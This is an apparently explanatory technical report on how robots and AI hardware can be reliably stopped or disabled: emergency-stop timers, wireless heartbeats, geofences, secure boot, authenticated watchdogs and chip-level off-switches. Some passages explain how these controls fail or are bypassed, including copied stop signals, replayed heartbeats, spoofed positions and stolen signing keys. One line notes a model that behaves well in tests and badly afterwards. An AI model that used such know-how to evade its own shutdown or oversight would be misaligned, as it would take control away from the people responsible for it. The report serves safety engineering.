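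3. If the robot settles early, the power can go early.
4. When the timer runs out, a separate circuit removes torque from every joint, and the stop stays latched.

The main controller must not be able to pause, reset or lengthen the timer, and pressing the button again must not restart it. The cut-off must apply even if the robot reports that it is on a staircase or holding a patient, because a compromised controller could falsely report either. The circuit must also have its own power supply, so that it still completes the cut-off if the main battery is drained.

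An attacker can still use the robot until the timer expires. The table shows how far away a person must be when someone presses the button, including 1.63 metres for the fall itself. The calculation assumes constant speed and ignores sliding. The slower speed is the reduced-speed limit for industrial robots.

| Time limit | Distance walked at 1.5 m/s | Safe distance at 1.5 m/s | Safe distance at 0.25 m/s |
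|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.75 m | 2.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 2 seconds | 3 m | 4.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.5 m | 9.1 m | 2.9 m |

The last column applies to a hijacked robot only if something other than the main controller enforces the speed limit. A robot that can run needs larger distances than any in the table.

A short time limit protects people from a hijacked robot but makes healthy robots fall more often. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 humanoids has one emergency stop per robot per week, and in one stop out of a hundred the robot cannot sit down in time because it is on a slope, boxed in by shelves or carrying something awkward. That makes 5,200 falls a year, nearly all of them by robots that nobody had attacked. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and a maker would have to measure the real rate before choosing the limit. Doubling the limit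 might prevent most of those falls, but it would also double the distance a hijacked robot could walk.

The right limit therefore depends on where the robot works. Behind a fence, a fall does little harm beyond what it costs in money, so the limit can be short. In a home, a falling robot may hit a child, but an attacker who still controls the robot's arm may also hit the child. The robot falls only once, whereas it can strike repeatedly while it has power.

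A design could remove torque from the arms immediately and keep the legs powered for a second or two longer, which would release a person caught in the robot's grip sooner. But limp arms drop whatever they hold, and because arms help with balance, this design would also cause some falls that a full controlled stop would have avoided.

### Draft rules and a dispute over a certified stop

No published safety standard settles how a humanoid should stop. Prather and Keller find that robot safety standards generally assume a fixed or statically stable base. The one exception they identify, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, does not exclude balancing robots, but its stability checks cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. The maker alone must therefore prove that a humanoid is safe enough.

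ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, is meant to fill the gap. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists it as a working draft in June 2025. According to DIN, the German standards body, a project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consultation on the text. The draft may have advanced since, but a committee draft is well short of a published standard. Tech Briefs names employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics among the leaders of the American delegation, so companies that will have to meet the requirements are helping to write them. This is normal in standards work, and few people outside these companies have stopped a walking robot often enough to know what goes wrong.

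The draft covers legged robots and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses. The published scope covers intended use and misuse the maker could reasonably foresee, with no explicit reference to a hijacked controller.

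Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, says he had urged executives to keep a certified emergency-stop system and had objected when the company allegedly discontinued safety certification efforts.

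Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025) also reports allegations that Figure dropped an emergency-stop certification and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. The complaint also alleges that the Figure 02 humanoid produced more than enough force in impact tests to fracture an adult's skull. If that is accurate, a slow or unreliable stop could be fatal even if the robot doesn't fall.

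Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure denies the allegations, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and calls his claims falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Available coverage records no ruling, settlement or trial date, and the current status of the case is unconfirmed. The allegations are therefore not evidence that Figure's stop was defective. Even if Figure did drop a certification, that alone would not show that the button did not work, but it would mean that customers and staff had to take the company's word that it did.

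## How reliable are wireless stops, remote disabling and geofences?

A robot that walks around a warehouse is often out of reach of the person who needs to stop it. A radio remote, a command from the maker's servers or a boundary on the robot's map can stop it without anyone walking over. But each puts more parts between the person and the motors than a wired button does, and these parts fail in ways that a wire does not.

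### Stop commands and heartbeats

A wireless stop command fails if the remote's battery is flat or the robot has walked behind a lift shaft that blocks the signal. For about the first half-second, the operator cannot tell whether the command has failed or the robot is about to stop.

A heartbeat avoids this problem because a timer in the robot's receiver triggers a stop when the messages cease. IEC 62745, the 2017 international standard for wireless operator controls on machinery, calls a stop triggered by a command an active stop and one triggered by missing messages a passive stop. It gives an out-of-range remote, a failed battery and electromagnetic interference as examples of what can cause a passive stop.

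A remote can use both methods. Pressing the button sends a stop command, which normally takes effect almost at once. The remote then stops sending heartbeats, so the timer stops the robot if the command was lost.

### How many missed heartbeats should stop the robot?

Radio links lose messages routinely, so a robot that stopped at the first missing heartbeat would hardly move. Suppose the remote sends $f$ heartbeats a second, each has a probability $p$ of not arriving, and the robot stops after $n$ misses in a row. A run of misses starts when one heartbeat arrives and the next does not. If the losses are independent, the number of false stops per second is about

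$$f\,(1-p)\,p^{n}$$

The table applies this to 20 heartbeats a second, of which 10 percent are lost. The distance is how far a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second travels before the timer runs out, not including braking distance.

| Misses before a stop | Delay | Distance walked | False stops in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 seconds | 0.38 m | about 16 a day |
| 6 | 0.3 seconds | 0.45 m | about 3 every two days |
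| 8 | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 m | about one every two months |
| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 0.75 m | about one in 18 years |

Raising the limit by one miss adds a twentieth of a second to the delay and cuts false stops by a factor of ten. For 10,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year, a limit of five misses would produce about 1,300 false stops per robot per year, while a limit of ten would produce about 130 across the whole fleet. By this estimate, the extra quarter of a second seems well worth accepting, especially for a humanoid that may fall when it loses its signal, as Digit once did.

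Real radio losses come in bursts, though. A forklift parks in front of the antenna, or a nearby transmitter starts up, and every heartbeat fails until the obstacle or the interference has gone. Let $r$ be the probability that a heartbeat fails to arrive when the one before it also failed. The rate of false stops becomes

$$f\,p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,n-1}$$

If $r$ equals $p$, this formula reduces to the first one. If $r$ is 50 percent and the average loss is still 10 percent, ten misses in a row occur about 170 times a day, compared with once in 18 years if losses are independent.

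A link with a very low average loss rate can still have gaps long enough to stop a robot. A single 0.6-second blackout each day adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the average loss, yet it stops the robot every day. Anyone choosing a timeout therefore needs to know how long the gaps last where the robot will work, and the average loss rate on a data sheet gives little indication of that.

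Sending heartbeats faster helps less than the first formula suggests. At 100 a second, a limit of ten misses would cut the delay to a tenth of a second. If losses were independent, this would cause about one false stop every three and a half years, but ten heartbeats sent within a tenth of a second are likely to be lost in the same burst. Adding a second radio on a different frequency works better, as long as its antenna is placed so that one obstacle cannot block both.

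False stops are also a safety problem, because staff who have to reset a robot several times a shift have a strong incentive to lengthen the timeout or bypass it.

### What a safety-rated message carries

The receiver must reject messages that are corrupted, out of date or from the wrong sender. If any message could reset its timer, someone could easily keep the robot running by mistake or on purpose. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a message format that allows these checks, based on IO-Link Wireless, an industrial radio system for sensors and actuators.

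Each message contains a number that identifies the device's place in the radio schedule, so a receiver does not act on a message meant for its neighbour. A counter that goes up with every message lets the receiver detect messages that are missing, repeated or out of order. A four-byte checksum of the rest of the message lets it detect errors where noise has flipped bits.

As in a wired safety network, the checksum cannot be used to verify who sent the message, so the format adds an authentication code that only someone with a secret key can compute. The code covers the data, the device number, the counter and the checksum. For messages from the remote it is 32 bits, so a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. Somebody guessing 20 times a second would need nearly seven years on average.

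Authentication alone does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The five-bit counter in this format repeats every 32 messages, or every 1.6 seconds at 20 messages a second, so an old message could look current unless the encryption also includes something that never repeats. Replay matters more for a heartbeat than for a stop command, because a replayed heartbeat can keep a robot running after its operator has let go. Spot's stop service addresses this by sending the remote device a new challenge each time, so an old answer does not match.

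The timeout is the last check. It catches whatever the other fields cannot, including a link that has gone completely silent.

### What IEC 62745 requires

IEC 62745 covers the link between an operator's control station and a machine, and leaves the choice of frequency and protocol to the maker. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial-robot standard, refers to it.

Many of its rules make a fault end transmission, which then leads to a stop. A remote must stop transmitting if it detects a fault that could disable one of its safety functions. The operator must also be able to end transmission quickly, such as by pulling out the battery without a tool.

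When the link returns, the machine must not start moving on its own. The receiver has to ignore commands for hazardous motion until it receives a neutral frame, a message in which no such command is active. If an operator is still pushing the joystick when the signal comes back, the machine stays still until the operator releases the joystick and pushes it again.

The standard also limits how often a corrupted message may pass as a valid one. One way to comply is to show that this happens with a probability below $10^{-8}$ per message when noise flips one bit in a thousand. For safety functions there is a further limit, on the rate of undetected errors per hour:

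$$\Lambda = R \times \nu \times b$$

Here $R$ is the probability of an undetected error per message, $\nu$ is the number of safety messages per hour, and $b$ is the number of receivers. $\Lambda$ must stay below 1 percent of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function.

This second limit is much stricter. A remote that sends 20 heartbeats a second sends 72,000 an hour. The weakest PL c function may fail dangerously at most $3 \times 10^{-6}$ times an hour, so undetected errors may account for at most $3 \times 10^{-8}$ failures an hour. With one receiver, $R$ must then be below about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, which is about 24,000 times lower than the general limit. If 100 robots use the same remote, $R$ must be another 100 times lower.

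These figures cover only random noise, not deliberate attacks. The 2017 edition requires a key switch, access code or similar barrier only "where prevention of unauthorised operation" is required. The 2025 draft revision drops that condition, so every remote would need such a barrier. Its table of contents also lists a clause on cybersecurity and graded levels of protection against jamming and against recording and replaying signals.

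The draft requires every safety function of a wireless control to meet at least SIL 1 or PL c. In both cases, a single fault must not disable the function. The draft also states that a wireless emergency stop must not be a machine's only one, so the robot needs another stop button on or near its body.

National committees had until 20 February 2026 to vote on the draft. DIN lists its German version for December 2026, and the European catalogue lists publication for June 2027. The text could still change, and for now makers design to the 2017 edition.

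A remote that meets either edition of the standard may still fail to stop a robot whose main controller is compromised. The standard specifies the receiver's stop output, which is the connection that carries the stop signal to the machine, and accepts a data-bus interface for this purpose. If the main controller has to act on a stop message sent over the bus, an attacker who has taken over the controller can ignore the message. Wiring the receiver to the safe-torque-off inputs of the motor drives avoids this problem because the stop then doesn't depend on the main controller.

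### A stop button that moves between cells

Beuster and colleagues designed their system for a worker who carries one stop button between robot cells. The button must disconnect from one cell's receiver and connect to the next, and pressing it during the switch does not stop any robot by radio.

To measure how long this takes, the team cabled one device to two receivers in a shielded set-up and weakened the signal with an adjustable attenuator, as distance would. They recorded 300 connections at each setting.

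With a strong signal and the safety features switched on, connecting to a single receiver took 0.48 seconds on average and at most 0.51 seconds. At the weakest signal that still allowed a connection, the average was 2.9 seconds and the maximum was 5.9 seconds. The safety features added only about 25 milliseconds.

Handing over from one receiver to the other took roughly a tenth of a second longer in good conditions, partly because the device must close the first connection before it opens the second. A few attempts at moderate signal strength took up to about 2.6 seconds. Beuster and colleagues report that 99 percent of handovers finished within 0.95 seconds at the lowest signal strength they consider usable.

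A half-second timeout would therefore stop the robots at nearly every handover. A one-second timeout would tolerate almost all handovers, but a robot could walk 1.5 metres before the timer ran out. The team suggests a quick safety check after each handover before the stop function counts as ready again. For more demanding uses, it suggests giving the device two radios, so that one can connect before the other disconnects. Two radios seem better for a worker walking among moving robots, who is least able to wait for a check.

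The experiment shows that a safety-rated handover is feasible, but it did not include stopping a robot. The signals also travelled through cables, where forklifts and passing people could not cause bursts of loss, so gaps may well be longer on a factory floor.

### The radio cut-off on Unitree's robot dogs

Unitree's robot dogs have the simplest kind of radio cut-off, a stop command with no heartbeat. According to Vice, a pseudonymous hacker found a receiver attached to the board that distributes battery power to the robot's systems. The receiver shuts the robot down when it picks up a particular signal, which can be sent from a remote that comes with some of the dogs.

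The hacker copied the signal, and the copy worked as well as the original. In a video, the robot seizes up and drops to the ground. The receiver evidently does not check who sent the command, so anyone nearby with suitable equipment could stop the robot.

Vice presents this as welcome news, because a video of a similar robot dog carrying a submachine gun had alarmed people shortly before. A stop that works for anyone would help bystanders, but a burglar could also use it to disable a dog that inspects a building.

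The cut-off may be better protected against a hijacked main controller than against strangers. It acts on the power board, below the planning and motion software, so an attacker who has hijacked that controller could not block it unless the controller can switch off the receiver or change the receiver's firmware. Vice does not report whether it can. Even a perfectly authenticated stop command is useless if a hijacked main controller has to carry it out.

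Authentication would keep strangers from using the cut-off, but the robot would still miss the command if it were out of range or if someone jammed the signal. Only a heartbeat solves that problem, because the robot stops when it no longer receives the signal. Authentication can also make the robot harder to stop in an emergency, when the nearest person may not have the right remote. Accepting a stop from anyone, as a red button does, may be reasonable for a small robot that is safe without power, but a forged stop could itself cause an injury if the robot is a humanoid carrying a load past people.

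### The malfunction at the World Robot Conference

In August 2026, a humanoid robot thrashed on the floor of the World Robot Conference in Beijing while staff tried to subdue it. People widely shared video of it as evidence that nobody could switch the robot off.

The footage shows less than that. *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, relays a video item from the Chinese portal Cnwest. A visitor filmed the robot as it collapsed at an exhibitor's stand and rolled around, and the stand's staff could not bring it under control. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) adds that the robot lay on its back, moving its arms and legs violently, while several engineers tried to restrain it.

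The cause is less certain. NDTV writes that the remote-control connection "reportedly" failed and embeds a social-media post that makes the same claim. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the lost connection to unnamed reports. RIA Novosti does not mention a lost connection. The claim that the staff could not cut the power is also an inference, as NDTV says only that they "appeared to struggle" to do so.

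None of these reports names the maker, and no explanation from the maker or the organisers has been found. It is therefore unknown whether the robot had an emergency stop, whether anyone pressed it, and whether the link failed before the fall, after it or not at all.

If the link did fail first, the robot either had no passive stop or had one that left its motors running. Alternatively, the link may have been fine and the balance software may have kept driving the joints after the robot fell. The usual objection to cutting a humanoid's power is that it will fall, but in either case this robot was already lying on its back, so removing the torque would have ended the danger at almost no risk.

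### Disabling a machine through its maker's servers

A manufacturer can disable a machine on another continent if the machine regularly contacts the manufacturer's servers. A server checks that the person giving the command has an authorized account, then sends the command to the machine over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. Software on the machine then prevents it from starting or limits what it can do.

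Remote disabling is a poor emergency stop. The command may not reach the robot for hours if it is offline, and the person who sends it usually cannot see whether the robot is on a staircase or holding something heavy. Blocking the robot's next start, rather than stopping it mid-task, avoids both problems, so remote disabling suits theft better than an accident in progress.

In the best-known case, CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly 5 million dollars from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it was taken as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely and would not start. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could sell the machines for parts in any case. Because the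 thieves had the machines, they had unlimited time to work on the lock.

Remote disabling can also be used against a robot's owner. Harishankar Narayanan, an engineer, wrote in 2025 that his iLife robot vacuum had stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to its maker. He took it apart and reported finding a record of a remote command that had disabled it. He then reversed the change and got the vacuum running without the maker's servers. The claim that the maker disabled it on purpose rests on his account and his reading of the logs. Whether or not the maker acted on purpose, his repair suggests that the block was only a software setting, which anyone in control of the vacuum's computer could undo.

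Cutting off a machine's connection is an even simpler way to avoid a disable command. Makers can guard against this by designing the machine to work only while it holds a signed permission from the server that expires after hours or days unless renewed. If a thief removes the antenna, the machine stops working when its last permission expires.

However, a server failure can also disable honest customers' machines. Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and a connected robot renews it every hour. Every robot then has at least 23 hours left when the servers fail, so an outage lasting a working day stops no robots, while a stolen robot runs for at most a day. Shortening the permission to two hours would limit a thief to two hours, but an outage of just over an hour would begin to stop the fleet. A robot in a mine or on a remote farm may need a permission that lasts for weeks.

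If a robot's controller enforces commands and expiring permissions itself, an attacker who compromises it can delete the command, turn back the clock or skip the check. To work against such an attacker, the check has to run on a separate component that controls the power to the drives.

### How a geofence works, and how it fails

A geofence requires the robot to estimate its position, compare the estimate with a stored boundary and act on the result, for example by stopping, turning or blocking takeoff.

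Because the estimate is never exact and no robot stops instantly, the software has to act before the robot reaches the line. The necessary margin adds the largest position error, $e$, to the stopping distance at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$:

$$m = e + v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A walking robot that relies on satellite navigation with an error of up to 3 metres needs a margin of about 4.1 metres to stop inside its geofence, if it moves at 1.5 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Indoors, a robot that compares laser measurements with a map might have an error of 10 centimetres, which would reduce the margin to 1.2 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres a second with the same satellite error, reaction time and braking needs 48 metres. These inputs are illustrative, but margins of this size are small enough for a satellite-based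 geofence to keep a drone away from an airport, and too large for one to keep a robot on its own side of a corridor.

The geofence fails if any of the three steps goes wrong. The estimated position may be wrong because tall buildings reflect the satellite signals, someone transmits counterfeit ones, or a worker has carried the robot to another room. The software may then correctly calculate that the estimated position is inside the boundary while the robot is outside it.

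A geofence can fail even when the robot's position reading is correct, because the stored boundary may be wrong. The boundary may be out of date if a wall has moved since it was drawn, or enclose the wrong building if two coordinates in the file were swapped. An intruder who can edit the map can also defeat the geofence without tampering with the position sensor.

The final step can fail because the maker decides that the software should no longer enforce the boundary. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, used to block its drones from flying into certain restricted zones, such as those around airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, having made a similar change in parts of Europe the year before. DJI argued that responsibility lies with the pilot and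 enforcement with the authorities. The drones still estimate their position and compare it with a map, but a careless or hostile pilot can now ignore the warning and enter the zone.

On many robots, all three steps run on the main controller, so an attacker who takes it over can defeat the geofence by falsifying the position, moving the boundary or ignoring the result. Moving the comparison and the stop to a safety controller prevents the last two. The attacker can still falsify the position unless the safety controller has its own position sensor, and counterfeit signals can fool even a separate satellite receiver.

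### Zone sensors and walls

Safety-rated zone sensors do not rely on the robot's location, so they need no map and false satellite signals do not affect them. A safety laser scanner on a mobile robot sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. If something enters a preset field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs, which can connect directly to a safety controller or the motor drives. However, if the main controller chooses which field is active, an attacker who compromises it could select the smallest field while the robot moves at full speed.

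A scanner protects people near the robot, but it does not keep the robot in a particular area. A light curtain across a doorway can detect the robot as it leaves. With an arm bolted to the floor, the curtain can cut the power through a wire. A mobile robot carries its own battery, so the stop command has to travel by radio, and the reliability of the boundary again depends on a heartbeat and a timeout. If the timeout is half a second, a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second will be 75 centimetres past the doorway before it begins to stop.

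A wall needs no signal, and it still works when the robot's position estimate is wrong, the radio is jammed or an attacker has full control of the main controller. The barrier has to suit the robot, though. A legged robot can step onto a kerb that would stop a wheeled cart, and a humanoid with working hands may be able to open an ordinary door. Of the boundaries described here, a locked gate with its release outside the robot's reach depends least on the robot's software.

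## Can locked firmware keep a robot's safety code intact?

Some stops rely on firmware in a safety controller, radio receiver or motor drive. They still work after an attacker has hijacked the main controller, but only if the attacker cannot rewrite that firmware too. Firmware locks, which are meant to prevent rewriting, work well against an attacker who tries to install new code but much less well against one who exploits a bug in code the maker has already approved.

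### Checking each stage before it runs

Secure boot is a chain of checks that a computer makes while it starts:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip and that nobody can change afterwards.
2. This program reads the next one, the bootloader, from storage and computes its digest, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. It then uses the maker's public key to check that the signature supplied with the bootloader matches the digest. Only someone with the corresponding private key could have made that signature.
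3. If the signature matches, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way. If not, the computer refuses to continue.
4. The operating system can then check the robot's own programs before it loads them.

*SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, gives NVIDIA's Jetson computers as an example. They store the first program on the processor chip and fix the key with fuses that cannot be reset once burned.

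The last step, in which the operating system checks the motion software and the AI model before loading them, is easy to leave out. Without it, an intruder can alter either one and the robot will still pass every earlier check. Some robots lack the earlier checks as well. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that the main computer of Unitree's Go2 robot dog did not enforce secure boot. Someone with physical access could permanently replace its system software, and the owner would have no way to verify what the robot was running.

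Updates need the same protection. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how carmakers handle them. The carmaker keeps a root key, which authorizes the intermediate keys that sign the firmware. Each package also includes its version number, its target control unit and a rollback counter.

Firmware needs a version counter because the signatures on old versions stay valid. Without the counter, an attacker could reinstall a genuine version from two years ago and exploit a hole that the maker has since closed. A device with rollback protection stores a minimum version number in secure memory and rejects anything older. That memory must resist tampering and keep its contents when the power is cut. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that without such memory, or an outside service that keeps count, the protection lasts only as long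 as the version number stays in working memory.

Rollback protection makes it harder to undo a bad robot update. If new walking software makes a humanoid trip on carpet, the owner cannot go back to the previous version until the maker signs the old code again under a higher version number.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this code. It does not prove that the code is safe, because makers often sign code that contains bugs, and they can also sign an AI model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Nor does it prove that the maker approved the code. *Automotive HSMs* warns that an attacker who obtains a signing key can send malicious firmware with valid signatures to a whole fleet.

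The check also happens only when the code loads. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program can change what it does in memory without altering the signed copy in storage. *TRACES* (2024) describes a defense for ordinary microcontrollers in which a protected supervisor records the path the program takes through its own code and reports it to an outside verifier. If the path is wrong, the supervisor can freeze the device, disable the program or erase it. These responses suit a sensor better than a motor drive, which should remove torque before freezing.

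The code that checks the firmware can itself have flaws. *Mjolnir* (2026) lists published vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open-source design for the component that anchors a chip's security. One let a firmware update bypass authentication, and another let an attacker bypass secure boot. Manufacturers can patch most such code, but not the part permanently built into the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that secure boot does not fully resist an attacker with physical access, who can interfere with the chip while it checks a signature.

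### A timer that only an outsider can postpone

An intruder who gets in after start-up can stay until the next restart and can ignore any request to restart. Many computers have a watchdog timer, which resets them if their software stops sending it a signal. The timer catches a frozen program, but malware can send the signal as easily as the original software.

An authenticated watchdog accepts only signed messages from a trusted party. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, built one into a system called CIDER, which lets the owner of many connected devices recover them even if attackers control all of them. It works like this:

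1. After a reset, trusted start-up code checks the firmware, starts the timer and gives it the owner's public key. The code then write-protects itself. Until the next reset, no software on the device can undo either step.
2. As the timer counts down, the firmware asks it for a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The firmware sends the nonce to the owner's server, with a signed statement of which firmware the device loaded.
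3. If the server approves, it signs a message that contains the nonce and the number of seconds by which to postpone the reset.
4. The timer checks the signature and the nonce, which rules out replayed messages, then extends the countdown.
5. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer triggers the processor's reset pin. The start-up code runs again and, if the server no longer approves the installed firmware, downloads a replacement before starting anything else.

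The team tested CIDER on three boards that cost between about 15 and 240 dollars. The timer ran on a separate microcontroller that costs less than 3 dollars in volume. Even with a renewal every minute, benchmark programs ran only 0.28 to 0.64 percent slower on average. Start-up took noticeably longer, especially when the device had to contact the server:

| Board | Without CIDER | With permission already stored | After asking the server | After installing a small update |
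|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 6.42 s | 15.6 s |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 8.61 s | 20.8 s |
| Nucleo-L476RG | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s |

*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) concludes that neither CIDER nor its successor, Lazarus, which runs the timer in a protected area of the main processor, guarantees recovery. Attackers can make a device unavailable by tampering with its signed messages, or prevent recovery altogether by exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware. A redesign adds a minimal operating mode for use during an attack. It raises availability under a network attack from 1.66 percent with Lazarus to 99.95 percent, counting time in the minimal mode as available. For a robot that can safely sit still, lost availability is mostly a nuisance. Failed recovery is worse because the intruder may keep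 control.

### What a ten-minute timer achieves

Suppose a robot has a ten-minute timer, and its operators discover that an intruder controls the robot. They stop sending renewals. In the worst case, the last renewal arrived a moment earlier, so the intruder has ten more minutes. The reset and a small update then take another 16 to 30 seconds on the boards in the table.

An authenticated watchdog is useful for removing an intruder whom nobody can reach. It cannot replace an emergency stop or a heartbeat that halts motion within half a second, because a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 900 metres in ten minutes.

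The ten minutes start at the last valid message, not at the break-in. In CIDER, the device reports which firmware it loaded at start-up. An intruder who takes over that firmware while it is running can use its keys to send the same report, so the server will keep approving renewals until somebody notices. If that takes three weeks, the intruder has control for three weeks and ten minutes.

Two details of the design could extend the ten-minute limit. Each message adds time to the countdown instead of resetting it to ten minutes, so the server has to keep count of the messages, or an intruder could accumulate hours in advance. The firmware can also fetch permission for its next start-up ahead of time, to avoid the wait shown in the table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this lets outdated or compromised firmware survive one more reset, which would raise the limit to about twenty minutes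 plus two resets. They suggest a shorter timer to compensate.

All this assumes that the clean image lacks the flaw that let the intruder in. If the flaw is still there and the intruder needs 30 seconds to break in again, they control the robot more than 90 percent of the time, even though it keeps resetting. CIDER can install a corrected version before the firmware starts. It can also start a "safe mode" with the network switched off. A lift in this mode, for example, would still carry passengers but no longer accept remote diagnostics. If the problem is an AI model that the operators installed themselves, neither option helps unless they replace the model, because a reset loads the same one again.

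An intruder can also return through stored data. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examines cFS, a satellite software framework that reloads start-up scripts and saved program memory after a restart without independently verifying them, so a compromised program can resume where it left off. A robot that reloads its maps, schedules and calibration files without checking them has the same weakness. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) proposes that systems periodically return to a state that the vendor has declared secure. A robot's vendor would have to include its stored files in that declaration.

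### Restarting a machine that is moving

Resetting a robot's controller is more dangerous than resetting a sensor because it leaves a moving machine without guidance. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) address this by calculating how long an attacker would need to cause physical damage and restarting the controller before then.

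After each restart, the controller keeps its network connections off while simple, trusted software steers the machine away from danger. It then looks for a time $\delta$ until the next restart that satisfies

$$\text{Reach}_{\le\, \delta + T_r}(x,\ \text{any commands}) \subseteq S$$

Here $x$ is the machine's current state, $T_r$ is the time a restart takes and $S$ is the set of safe states. The condition means that no sequence of commands could push the machine out of $S$ before the restart finishes. The trusted software must also be able to recover from whatever state the attacker leaves the machine in. A separate timer chip accepts the value of $\delta$ only once per restart, while the network is still off, so an attacker who gains access later cannot change it.

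The results depended on how quickly the system could become unsafe. For a small laboratory helicopter on a stand, the longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds, and its normal controller was available only 64.3 percent of the time. For a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 degrees, the interval could be as long as 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, and availability was 99.9 percent. In the harshest test, malicious code switched off the helicopter's fans as soon as each protected period ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but it made no progress along its path.

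A humanoid would be at least as hard to protect as the helicopter, because an attacker could make it fall in about a second. The helicopter's controller restarted in 0.39 seconds, much faster than most computers running a full operating system. Slow wheeled robots are better candidates. A cart whose hardware limits it to 0.25 metres a second needs 20 seconds to reach a staircase five metres away. If its computer takes 10 seconds to restart, the cart can run for nearly 10 seconds between restarts, which is safe but impractical. In an open hall with 100 metres of clear floor, it could run for more than six minutes between restarts.

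In this design, the actuators keep following the last command during a restart, so a robot arm that was pressing someone against a wall might keep pressing. Where losing torque is safe, the signal that resets the computer should also trigger safe torque off.

*Chameleon* (2026) responds to attacks without a full restart. It divides a machine's firmware into parts by task, such as updating a drone's altitude. When it detects an attack, it replaces only the affected part with a machine-learning model trained to imitate that part. This is attractive for a robot that would fall during a restart. But unlike a restart timer, the system has to detect the attack first, and the model that then helps control the machine is an imperfect imitation.

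### Trusted code on a compromised chip

A reset is a crude way to regain control when only one reliable action is needed, such as stopping a motor. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) presents hardware that guarantees a small trusted program will run when a chosen event occurs, even if an attacker controls all the other software on the chip. The event can be a button press, a timer or an incoming network message.

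The hardware monitors the processor's signals to prevent other software from changing the trusted program or the settings that trigger it, and from interrupting the program while it runs. Any attempt causes a reset, after which the trusted program runs before anything else. The prototype added 2.3 percent more logic and 4.8 percent more registers to a simple microcontroller, with no discernible slowdown. The team used automated proofs to verify that the hardware met its specification. In one demonstration, the trusted program sounded an alarm when a sensor detected too much heat.

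Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot, but it would suit stops that rely on firmware. On the remotely driven wheelchair described earlier, for example, it could ensure that the safety controller ran its stop routine even after an attacker had changed the rest of that controller's software. The proofs do not cover the trusted program itself, so a mistake in the stop routine would remain. The design is for chips with a few kilobytes of memory, so it fits a power board or a simple safety controller better than the computer that runs the AI.

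### Authorization that runs out

When an authenticated watchdog expires, the device restarts and can resume operating with approved software. Expiring authorization, the theft protection described earlier, instead keeps the device disabled until someone renews its permission, but a thief may be able to replace the software that checks that permission.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the chips that run AI. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. When the power comes on, a block's allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce, and the authorizing party returns a signed licence for that nonce, which tops up the allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

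Using many blocks is meant to deter people with physical access to the chip. Disabling one block might be feasible, but to use the chip, a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of a large AI chip.

The signing keys become the weak point. Anyone who stole them could authorize any chip, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently. The proposed remedies are backups in several places, different keys for different batches, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign.

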